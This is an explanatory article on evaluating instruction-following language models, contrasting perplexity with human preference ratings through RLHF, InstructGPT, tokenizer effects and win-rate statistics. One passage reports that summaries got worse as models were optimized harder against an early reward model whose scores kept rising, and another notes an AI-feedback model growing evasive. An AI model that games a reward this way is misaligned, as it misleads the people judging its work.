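# Human preference ratings versus perplexity in evaluating instruction-following language models

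## What are perplexity and a human preference rating?

Perplexity and human preference ratings are two ways of measuring how good a language model is. Perplexity is a number computed from the probabilities a model assigns to existing text. A lower number means the model predicts the text better. A human preference rating is a person's judgment of answers that models have written, for instance which of two answers to the same question is better. Researchers long compared language models by perplexity. Once developers wanted models that follow instructions, they came to rely mostly on human ratings, though they still use perplexity at an earlier stage of building the same models.

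### From text predictor to assistant

Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A component called the tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs only a probability for each entry in the vocabulary as the next token. To generate an answer, a program repeatedly runs the model, picks a token based on those probabilities and adds it to the text. The rule for picking tokens is called decoding, and the simplest rule always takes the most probable token.

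A base model has only been pretrained, that is, trained to predict the next token across a large body of text. It continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. An assistant model, or instruction-following model, is a base model trained further to do what users ask. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023) describes the goal as a model that understands a task from instructions and produces the corresponding response, even for tasks absent from its training.

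A well-known recipe for that further training comes from OpenAI. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general requests, producing the InstructGPT models. The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example answers to prompts (the text a user gives the model), and the team trained the base model to predict those answers token by token, using the same training objective as in pretraining.

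Then the contractors compared answers that models had written, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their verdicts. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, $r$. The gap between the numbers for two answers A and B gives the probability that a rater (a person who gives preference ratings) will choose A:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

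Equal numbers mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model to train the fine-tuned model further. The fine-tuned model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the fine-tuned model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. People take no direct part in this step, for which Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts without human labels. Both teams also subtracted a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had after supervised fine-tuning. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing into a single way of answering and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

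### How perplexity works

For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

The perplexity formula uses the probability that the model gave to the actual next token at each position. The probabilities it gave to other tokens matter only because they leave less for the correct one.

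If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25 to the four tokens of a text, the negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. Their average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is $2^2 = 4$. Natural logarithms give the same perplexity, because the average is then about 1.386 and $e^{1.386} \approx 4$. The model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

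A perfect predictor would score 1, the theoretical minimum, as Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 would score 50,000. One badly predicted token can raise perplexity sharply. If the model in the example had given the last token a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.25, its perplexity would have risen from 4 to about 16.

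Many researchers report log-perplexity, which is the average before the exponential is applied. It equals the cross-entropy loss that pretraining reduces. When developers measure it on held-out text during training, they call it validation loss. Held-out text is kept out of the training data because a model could otherwise score well by having memorized it. Log-perplexity in bits is also the average number of bits per token that an ideal compressor built on the model would need to store the text.

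OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), relies on this link between prediction and compression in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposes perplexity as a shared measure for developers' safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the data behind the proposal as log-perplexities for 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed held-out set drawn from the company's own code. Perplexity is therefore still in use, but as a measure of base models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, when models learn, among other things, to be helpful assistants.

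A perplexity score is also hard to interpret without knowing which text was used and how it was fed to the model. A low score on OpenAI's code would not guarantee a low score on casual conversation. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe a technical problem with long documents in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. If a document has 4,500 tokens and the model can process only 2,048 at a time, the evaluator has to split it. The first tokens of each piece then have almost no context and are hard to predict, which raises the perplexity, especially for models with short context windows. Overlapping the pieces reduces this effect but takes more computation. Evaluators who split the same document differently can therefore get different perplexities from the same model.

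### Why the tokenizer gets in the way

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the tokenizer cuts a text into. The model gave the four-token text above a probability of $0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.125 \times 0.25 = 1/256$. Suppose a second model, with longer tokens, cuts the same text into two and gives each a probability of 1/16. The whole text again gets 1/256, so the two models predicted it equally well. But the second model averages 4 bits per token instead of 2, so its perplexity is 16 instead of 4.

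The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text itself. Characters will do, and so will bytes, the units in which computers store text. Biderman and colleagues give the conversion to bits per byte, for a text of $N$ tokens and $B$ bytes:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N}{B} \times \log_2(\text{PPL})$$

In the example, both models score 8/16, or 0.5 bits per byte, as they should. The figure per character would be the same for plain English, but not for Hindi or Chinese, because most characters in those scripts take three bytes each in the common UTF-8 encoding. Figures per byte and per character therefore should not be listed in the same column.

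In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) passes on a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has roughly twice the vocabulary. If it splits the same code into fewer tokens, each token carries more bits, and an uncorrected chart would make GPT-4o look worse relative to GPT-4 than it was.

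Researchers disagree about whether dividing by bytes makes scores comparable across tokenizers. Many accept that it does. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) calls bits per byte directly comparable because the byte count is a property of the raw text, and *Byte Language Models* (2026) relies on the same conversion for a fair comparison on 18,523 held-out documents. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) disagree in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, arguing that models that have learned nothing ought to tie. An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary about the same probability, so its score per token depends only on the size of the vocabulary, with 8 bits for 256 tokens and 16 bits for 65,536. A larger vocabulary therefore raises the bits per token but lowers the number of tokens per byte, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, untrained models get their best bits per byte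 with a vocabulary of about 24,000, compared with about 117,000 for Russian and 504 for Hindi.

This flaw is real but easy to overstate, because a head start that exists before training may shrink during it. Schaeffer and Koyejo also looked at trained models, using one network design that other researchers had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. They compared bits per byte on four benchmarks with the models' scores on them. If lower bits per byte meant a better model, the correlation would be strongly negative. It ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on grade-school mathematics. The benchmark scores were noisy, which would weaken any correlation, but small differences in bits per byte between models with different tokenizers are still weak evidence that one model is better. Dividing by bytes does remove the large error in the 4-against-16 example, and the problem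 doesn't arise when the models share a tokenizer.

### How people rate answers

A preference rating can take several forms, the simplest of which is a choice between two answers. Stiennon and colleagues showed raters a Reddit post with two summaries and asked them to pick the better one. This task is quick to explain, and raters don't have to decide what counts as a "5". However, the comparison produces a winner even when both answers are terrible.

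Raters can also rank several answers at once. To speed up data collection, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36. These comparisons are worth less than the same number of separate judgments because they come from one person reading one prompt and overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as though they were independent, the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data. Training on all the pairs from a prompt as one unit fixed the overfitting.

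The third common form is a score on a scale. Both OpenAI teams had raters score quality from 1 to 7, and Stiennon and colleagues asked separately about coverage, accuracy and coherence as well as overall quality. Scores can show that both answers are poor, or that one is fluent and wrong, but two answers often get the same score. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024), Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann had three people rate each answer from 1 to 3 and kept the score that at least two gave, or a neutral 2 if all three differed. On the English tasks, ties made up about 56% of the comparisons on average. A finer scale would probably produce fewer ties, but raters may not be able to make the finer distinctions consistently.

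### A preference evaluation from start to finish

To test whether a new assistant model is better than the old one, a developer first needs prompts that resemble what users ask and that neither model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues took prompts that customers had submitted and split them by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test data. Customers had written these prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which might put plain GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers also ran the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

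Next, each model answers every prompt. The developer has to fix and report the decoding settings, since the same model can write noticeably better or worse under different ones. In their final human evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues always had the model choose the most probable next token, because this had worked better than more random settings.

The developer hides the models' names from the raters and randomizes which answer appears on the left. Answers in which a model gives its own name must be edited or removed. A rater who knows which answer comes from the new model may favor it, and a rater in a hurry may favor the answer on the left. Random order spreads the benefit of being on the left evenly over both models, though raters may still favor that side.

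The raters then judge the responses, following written guidelines on what counts as better. They usually didn't write the prompts, so they have to guess what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to guess as best they could and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Raters also disagree, so some developers collect several judgments on each pair of responses.

The developer must also decide whether to allow ties. Without ties, raters have to pick a winner even when the answers are equally good, so their choice is partly random. Allowing ties reflects their judgments more accurately, but the developer must then decide how to count them, which can change the reported win rate. For example, if the new model wins 180 comparisons, loses 100 and ties 120, its win rate is 60% when each tie counts as half a win, 64% when ties are excluded, and 45% when ties count as failures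 to win.

The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred one model's answer. With ties forbidden, 240 wins in 400 comparisons is a win rate of 60%. The standard error, which measures how much that figure would bounce around by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{400}} \approx 0.0245$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 55% to about 65%. Since 50% is well outside that range, chance alone is a poor explanation for the new model's lead. A smaller lead takes many more comparisons to establish. For a result near 50%, reducing the margin of error to two percentage points would take about 2,400. The calculation also assumes that the verdicts are independent. If the 400 verdicts came from 100 prompts with four raters each, the true uncertainty would be larger, because verdicts on the same pair of answers tend to agree.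 Published error bars also follow different conventions. Those in Ouyang and colleagues' paper are 95% intervals, while those in Stiennon and colleagues' paper show one standard error, which is about half as wide for the same data.

A win rate depends on the baseline a model is compared with. Stiennon and colleagues compared their models with the Reddit posters' own summaries. Ouyang and colleagues used one of their own supervised models, chosen because its performance was near the middle of the group. The same model would have a higher win rate against a weaker baseline, so win rates from different studies are not directly comparable. Ranking many models from pairwise votes also requires additional statistical methods.

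### Text that exists and text the model writes

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, while a preference rating evaluates text the model produced. Adiwardana and colleagues tested Meena, a Google chatbot, with both perplexity and human evaluation. They computed perplexity from how well Meena predicted what people said next in existing conversations, and the best version reached 10.2. Meena wrote nothing for this test, so its decoding settings didn't affect the result. For the human evaluation, Meena wrote replies to 1,477 short conversations, and crowd workers marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation so far. These yes-or-no labels aren't preferences, but they do evaluate text the model produced, which depends on its decoding settings.

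Computing perplexity requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not give out, as Biderman and colleagues note. Outsiders therefore often cannot compute perplexity for these models. A preference rating requires only the model's answers. However, a base model that has not learned to follow instructions may not give answers worth comparing, even though its perplexity is as easy to compute as any other model's.

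## Why did human preference become the main measure for assistant models?

Two OpenAI experiments, published in 2020 and 2022, did most to make human preference the main measure for assistant models. Until then, researchers had relied largely on automatic scores. They judged language models first by the probabilities the models assigned to standard text collections such as the Penn Treebank and WikiText-103, and later by results on large sets of tasks (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, 2022). They usually scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written reference.

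### Summaries of Reddit posts, 2020

Stiennon and colleagues used about 123,000 Reddit posts that included a short summary by the poster. They trained some models only to imitate these summaries and trained others on raters' comparisons as well, using RLHF.

Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model that learned from comparisons to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For an imitating model ten times larger, the figure was 43%, though raters did not compare the two models directly. A 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned from comparisons was preferred to the posters' summaries about 65% of the time, even after the team corrected for the length of its summaries. Raters also thought many of this model's summaries were good in their own right. They gave 45% of them full marks, 7 out of 7, compared with 20% for the imitating model of the same size and 23% for the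 posters' summaries.

The two kinds of model were not tested on equal terms, because raters spent thousands of hours on the comparisons and the team could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality example summaries for the imitating models. The experiment therefore does not settle whether comparisons are the best use of a rater's time, but it does show that making an imitating model ten times larger was not enough to match the model trained on comparisons.

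The same experiment undermined the automatic alternatives. When two summaries came from models trained by imitation, the one raters preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained on comparisons, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance. ROUGE also measures similarity to a reference summary, so it is useful only if the reference is good. On a well-known collection of news articles, raters preferred the first three sentences of the article to the human-written reference.

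The reward model could not replace raters either. The team trained several models to maximize the scores of an early reward model, some much more heavily than others. Raters liked the summaries more after light training but less after heavier training, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. With the heaviest training, its predictions were the opposite of the raters' choices, so selecting models by reward score alone would have favored some of the worst ones.

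### InstructGPT, 2022

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one narrow task, summarizing Reddit posts, to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. They wrote that "our main metric is labeler preference ratings".

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. It selected people who agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, and who wrote careful answers to delicate prompts. These contractors supplied the training data and also carried out the main evaluations. The test set had 3,196 prompts, all from customers outside the training data, with fewer than two per customer on average. The baseline was a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 trained further only with supervised fine-tuning. Raters also noted whether each answer ignored the instruction, broke an explicit constraint or made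 up facts.

The best-known result concerns size. Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The team also ran direct comparisons in which both models had 175 billion parameters:

| Opponent of the 175B InstructGPT | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, given the prompt alone | 85% (± 3) |
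| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% (± 4) |

Plain GPT-3 is a weak baseline because it is a base model. The researchers chose one prompt to show that InstructGPT can follow instructions in other languages. It asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT began the story. A few-shot prompt helps GPT-3 by putting text before the request that shows the model how to respond. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text, and the team used the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward score. The 71% against few-shot GPT-3 is therefore the better estimate of what the extra training added. The results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, although the larger InstructGPT models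 did slightly worse there.

FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks, such as classifying a text or answering questions about it, with instructions attached. They represented the main rival approach of training a model on many tasks that a computer can grade. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and kept the versions with the highest reward scores. Raters found the resulting models better than plain GPT-3, about as good as GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and worse than the supervised baseline. Since OpenAI built both models, the comparison is about the training data and is weak evidence about the models that other teams had released under those names.

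Ouyang and colleagues attributed the result to what customers wanted. Open-ended generation and brainstorming, such as writing an advertisement or listing ideas for regaining enthusiasm about a career, made up about 57% of use, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%. Public task collections consist largely of work that is easy to grade automatically, so they leave out most of what customers asked for. The researchers added that such collections rarely match the variety of real requests.

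InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some public tasks, including French-to-English translation and DROP, which tests reading comprehension with questions that often require counting or arithmetic. Without examples in the prompt, the large GPT-3 scored 27.5 out of 100 on DROP and the large InstructGPT scored 15.2. With examples, the gap nearly closed (35.3 against 33.3), and InstructGPT was ahead on some other tests. The team treated the lower scores as a secondary problem and reduced the losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. Making preference the main metric was therefore partly a decision about which tasks mattered, which the team justified with the usage figures.

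The method also needed little computation. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work at a quadrillion operations per second. That was under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI had to pay contractors as well, but the method improved ratings more than making the model a hundred times larger had.

### The argument for preference

The case for judging assistants this way rests on three premises:

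1. An assistant model should do what its user intends.
2. Most requests are open-ended and have no single correct answer.
3. People can compare answers more easily than they can specify a good one in advance.

If all three hold, a developer can't write a formula for a good answer, but can find out which model gives better ones by having people judge the answers.

The idea that a model should serve its user's intent has a longer history in AI safety research. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines the alignment problem as creating agents that behave as the user intends. Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea to language models, pointing out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely. Serving the user's intent is hard to dispute as a goal for a commercial assistant,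 but it is not always clear who the user is. A company that builds an app on the model may want answers that keep people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want. Users can also intend harm, so someone has to decide how raters should weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. OpenAI told raters to weigh them differently in training and in the final evaluation.

The share of requests with no single correct answer depends on who is making them. The 57% figure comes from OpenAI's early customers, and for most of the project the company selected them from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Other groups may ask for more code or more facts. Open-ended requests can also have parts that a computer could check. About a quarter of the prompts in the reward model's training data contained an explicit constraint, such as a limit on length. Still, many different stories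 could be good responses to a request for a story about a wise frog, and a score for resemblance to one of them would penalize the rest. Lou and colleagues consider human evaluation more accurate than automatic metrics because instructions often carry many constraints, some of them unstated. The premise that requests have no single correct answer is much weaker for the 18% that ask for a classification or an answer to a question, and those responses can often be scored for accuracy.

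The claim that comparing is easier than specifying comes from work on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks where a person can recognize good behavior but may be unable to demonstrate it. One task was a backflip by a simulated robot, which people can recognize even though it is unclear how to write a formula that rewards it. About an hour of human feedback was enough to train the robot. People compared pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds, and in the standard tests contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison. The team used comparisons because people found them easier than numerical scores "in some domains".

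Leike and colleagues made the general assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. However, they noted that a bare yes-or-no answer can take as much work to check as to find. For such cases, they proposed having the model explain its answer, since people can usually judge an explanation more easily than they can write one.

That remedy works only if people notice when a fluent explanation is wrong, and an experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that they may not. In it, 350 crowd workers solved crosswords while chatting with one of four language models, then rated how helpful it had been. On all five puzzles, users rated OpenAI's text-davinci-001, a GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions, as the most helpful. Yet its users got significantly more letters right on only one puzzle, and on another they did worse. The researchers suspect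 that users mistook confident, fluent misinformation for help. These users had half an hour with the model and a grid that exposed some of its mistakes, which is more than a rater usually gets. Today's models make fewer such mistakes, but Stiennon and colleagues expected the mistakes of stronger systems to be subtler. They left tasks that people cannot easily evaluate as a problem for later work.

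The argument is therefore strong for a story, an email or a list of ideas, where the reader's impression is a large part of what makes the answer good. It is weaker for a medical claim or a long calculation. Ouyang and colleagues accordingly tested truthfulness separately, using a public set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

### The rater did not write the prompt

Preference ratings are supposed to measure how well an answer serves the user, but raters usually have to guess what the user wanted. The raters in Ouyang et al. marked the user's intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts, and presumably misread others without realizing it.

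Random misreadings by raters mostly pull a win rate toward 50%, so they would make an 85% result look smaller than it should. A taste that raters share but users don't is more serious, because it could put the wrong model ahead.

Lee and colleagues found a possible case of this in a test of news summaries. Thirty-nine crowd workers corrected model-written summaries, and 18 others who had not worked with the model judged a sample of the original summaries. These outside judges found 89% of the summaries from text-babbage-001, a smaller instruction-tuned model, consistent with the article, compared with 65% of those from text-davinci-001. But the editors preferred text-davinci-001, rating its helpfulness 4.2 out of 5, against 3.4 for the smaller model, and they made fewer changes to its summaries. The smaller model copied longer passages from the article, which keeps a summary accurate but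 may make it less useful to an editor.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Each model had only 20 editing sessions, and the outside judges scored particular qualities such as consistency rather than overall preference, which might have given a different result. Users also saw the system adapt to their earlier corrections, which the outside judges could not. In the same study's quiz, users did best with the model they rated most helpful, text-davinci-001. They answered 69% of questions correctly with its help, against 48% to 54% with the other models.

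One remedy is to have the rater act as the user. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowd workers held the conversations themselves and chose between the models' replies. A rater then knows what the prompt meant, although someone paid to think of a question may care less about the answer than someone who needs it. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six raters instead read a description of a user and judged which answer to a coding request served that person better. Every rater then considers the same user, but still has to imagine what that user would like. The instructions also told raters not to judge correctness, which would matter to a real programmer.

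### The same raters supplied the training data

The same 40 contractors who made the comparisons used to train InstructGPT also judged it against GPT-3, which was not trained on those comparisons. InstructGPT could therefore have won by learning these contractors' particular preferences.

To answer this objection, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters who had produced none of the training data. These raters came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group.

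The team also tested whether reward models could predict the choices of raters they had not learned from. It split the raters into five groups, trained on the comparisons from four and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of the left-out raters 69.6% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so nearly all of the models' advantage over guessing carried over to new raters.

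These results make it unlikely that InstructGPT won by suiting particular raters' tastes, but they are less informative about tastes that both groups shared. The same two companies recruited both groups, and OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines and answered the contractors' questions about difficult cases. A preference that came from the guidelines, or from doing this kind of work for pay, could appear in both groups and look like general agreement. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their models were aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and did not claim that this group was the right one to ask. If the claim is limited to that group, the overlap between training and testing is not much of a flaw, because the test shows whether the method gave these people what they wanted. The overlap matters when a developer presents the same win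 rate as evidence about users in general.

### How later developers adopted the practice

By 2023, having human raters compare answers was a standard test. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), a survey of the field, describes two common setups, in which raters compare a model's answers either with those of a strong baseline or with answers written by people. But Lou and colleagues note that human evaluation is expensive, slow and hard to reproduce, so most researchers used it on only a small part of their test data.

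Many teams reported the results as Elo scores, a system developed for ranking chess players. Elo turns win rates into points, so that a gap of $D$ points between two models corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

for the higher-ranked one. A lead of 100 points means about 64%. The formula has the same shape as the one that converts reward scores into probabilities, and a reward gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points.

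Researchers continued to use human ratings for evaluation even when they were removing people from the training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the comparisons that human raters would otherwise make. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compares this method with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and measures overall quality by how often human raters prefer one model's answers to the other's. For harmlessness, the researchers had raters judge answers one at a time, because so many were equally safe that choosing the better one made little sense.

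Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) similarly calculated Elo scores from crowd workers' choices. One model learned only from AI feedback, and crowd workers rated it less helpful as training went on. Evasiveness also hurt its harmlessness score, because raters were told to penalize evasive answers when both answers were harmless. An evaluation based on the same AI feedback used in training might well have missed the decline.

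More recent projects have collected preferences differently. OpenAI mostly paid for one judgment per comparison to save money. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of comparisons, required three to five independent raters for each sample and barred them from using language models to decide. Its scale runs from one answer being much better to the other being much better, and raters could also mark that neither answer was valid.

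Researchers now also use the format for questions other than helpfulness. In *HAL* (2026), participants chatted with two models side by side and chose the one that felt more human. Their 326 comparisons produced win rates and Elo scores. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies assistants that remember earlier conversations, asked people which of two answers they would prefer to receive and deliberately did not tell them that a more personalized answer was better.

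## What does perplexity miss about a helpful answer?

A model's perplexity can fall without its answers improving, or rise even as they improve. This can happen because the calculation doesn't account for which tokens matter to a reader and doesn't require the model to write an answer.

### Every token counts the same

Suppose the test text is a 20-token answer that names Canberra as the capital of Australia and calls it a big inland city. Log-perplexity is an average over the tokens, so a model that halves the probability of one token adds

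$$\frac{\ln 2}{20} \approx 0.035$$

to it, which raises the perplexity by about 3.5%. If the lost probability belonged to "Canberra" and went to "Sydney", the model has become more likely to mislead someone. If it belonged to "big" and went to "large", nobody would care. The score changes by the same amount either way. Stiennon and colleagues gave this as one reason for training on preferences, since maximizing the likelihood of human text makes no distinction between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym.

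A serious error affects perplexity even less in a longer text. If a model predicts every token of a 1,000-token answer with certainty except the city, to which it gives a probability of 0.001, its log-perplexity is $\ln(1000)/1000 \approx 0.007$. Its perplexity is therefore 1.007, which is almost perfect. Yet if it always picks the most probable token, it will name the wrong city.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that a common class of language models can't avoid having low perplexity on some strings they get wrong. Their proof is about copying strings of zeros and ones. If a model can copy some endlessly long string with complete confidence, there must be other strings, each differing from it in one bit, that the model copies wrongly even though its log-perplexity on them approaches zero as they get longer. The team saw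 the same pattern, with more noise, when it asked Google's Gemma 3 4B to copy a row of zeros and then the same row ending in a one.

One response is to score only the tokens that matter, but someone has to decide which ones those are. A variant of perplexity called LongPPL automates the choice. According to *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), a second model predicts each token twice, once from the whole preceding text and once from a nearby chunk. LongPPL keeps the tokens that the full text makes clearly easier to predict and drops those that remain hard. The tokens it keeps depend on distant information, but they aren't necessarily the ones a user cares about. LongPPL also isn't always an improvement. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried two versions on short chains of reasoning, and their rank correlations with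 the outcome of interest were 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) takes "pivotal" tokens from existing benchmarks, compares two nearly identical prompts, and calculates how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those tokens. This method works when a benchmark already identifies the pivotal tokens. For an open-ended request, marking them would require much of the human judgment that perplexity was supposed to replace.

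Perplexity also mixes accuracy with confidence. If model A answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99%, its log-perplexity is 0.47. If model B answers 85% correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 85%, its log-perplexity is 0.42, which is better because lower is better. Model A scores worse because it gives the right answer a probability of only 1% whenever it is wrong, and perplexity penalizes that heavily. The penalty makes sense if someone will use the probabilities, for instance to decide when to check an answer, but a user who sees only the answers is better off with model A.

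Veličković and colleagues tested whether perplexity tracks accuracy in a small model trained to detect whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They saved a copy every 100 training steps and tested each on new strings. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, log-perplexity tracked accuracy closely, with a correlation of −0.94. On 128-bit strings the correlation turned positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. This is a toy task on which such models are known to perform poorly, so the result is weak evidence about how often the problem arises with ordinary requests. It does suggest more caution when using perplexity on material unlike the training data.

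### The test text may be a bad answer, or one of many good ones

Perplexity on held-out text is a sound measure of something, and Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show what that is. Let $P$ be the distribution of the human text, $R$ the model and $L$ the number of tokens in each text. On average,

$$\ln \text{PPL} = \frac{1}{L}\left[H(P) + D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, R)\right]$$

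The entropy $H(P)$ measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and it is the same for every model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in human text. When the test text and tokenizer are fixed, lower perplexity therefore means a closer match to what people write.

However, people write many bad answers. Suppose one in ten people who answer a question online get it wrong. The best possible predictor gives the wrong answer a probability of 10%, and its average log loss is 0.33. A model that gives the wrong answer a probability of only 2% has a log loss of 0.41, so it scores worse, though most users would prefer it. Stiennon and colleagues raised the same problem with training, because the likelihood objective pushes a model to put probability on every human example, including the poor ones.

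Even when every reference answer is excellent, perplexity can penalize a model for giving probability to other equally good answers. If there are eight equally good first tokens for a reply and a model gives each a probability of 1/8, the first token of the reference answer adds $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ to its total loss. That token adds nothing for a model that always begins the way the reference does. Over a 20-token answer, this token alone creates a difference of about 0.10 in log-perplexity between two models that may be equally helpful. Using many reference answers makes the result depend less on which answer was chosen, but a model still scores best by matching how often people use each wording, which isn't what users ask for.

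### The model predicts human text but continues its own

When a model answers a user, it builds on its own earlier tokens rather than on a passage a person wrote. One odd choice can leave it continuing text unlike its training data, which makes another odd choice more likely.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, worked out how much this could matter. If a model's average error per token on human text is $\epsilon$, its total error $E$ over $T$ tokens of its own writing satisfies

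$$T\epsilon \le E \le T^2\epsilon$$

The lower limit applies when errors don't build up, and the upper limit is the worst case. With an average error of 0.01 over 100 tokens, the total could be anywhere from 1 to 100 with no change in perplexity.

To test a real model, the team had the smallest GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages for up to 512 tokens. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same articles, stood in for an ideal writer. Accumulated error grew almost with the square of the continuation's length. Log-perplexity had a correlation of only 0.40 with the accumulated error per token, compared with 0.9997 for the error per token on human text, where a high correlation is nearly guaranteed by definition.

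A fine-tuned GPT-2 is a poor stand-in for an ideal writer, and Arora and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recovered from their own mistakes. GPT-2 is also very old. Newer evidence suggests that errors still build up in later models, at least on long step-by-step tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when the researchers removed older turns, including their mistakes, from its context. Asking models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes work on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models were no less affected, but the effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The buildup of errors may therefore be a much smaller problem for today's reasoning models. Perplexity on human text would not have revealed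 the buildup or shown that reasoning before answering prevented it.

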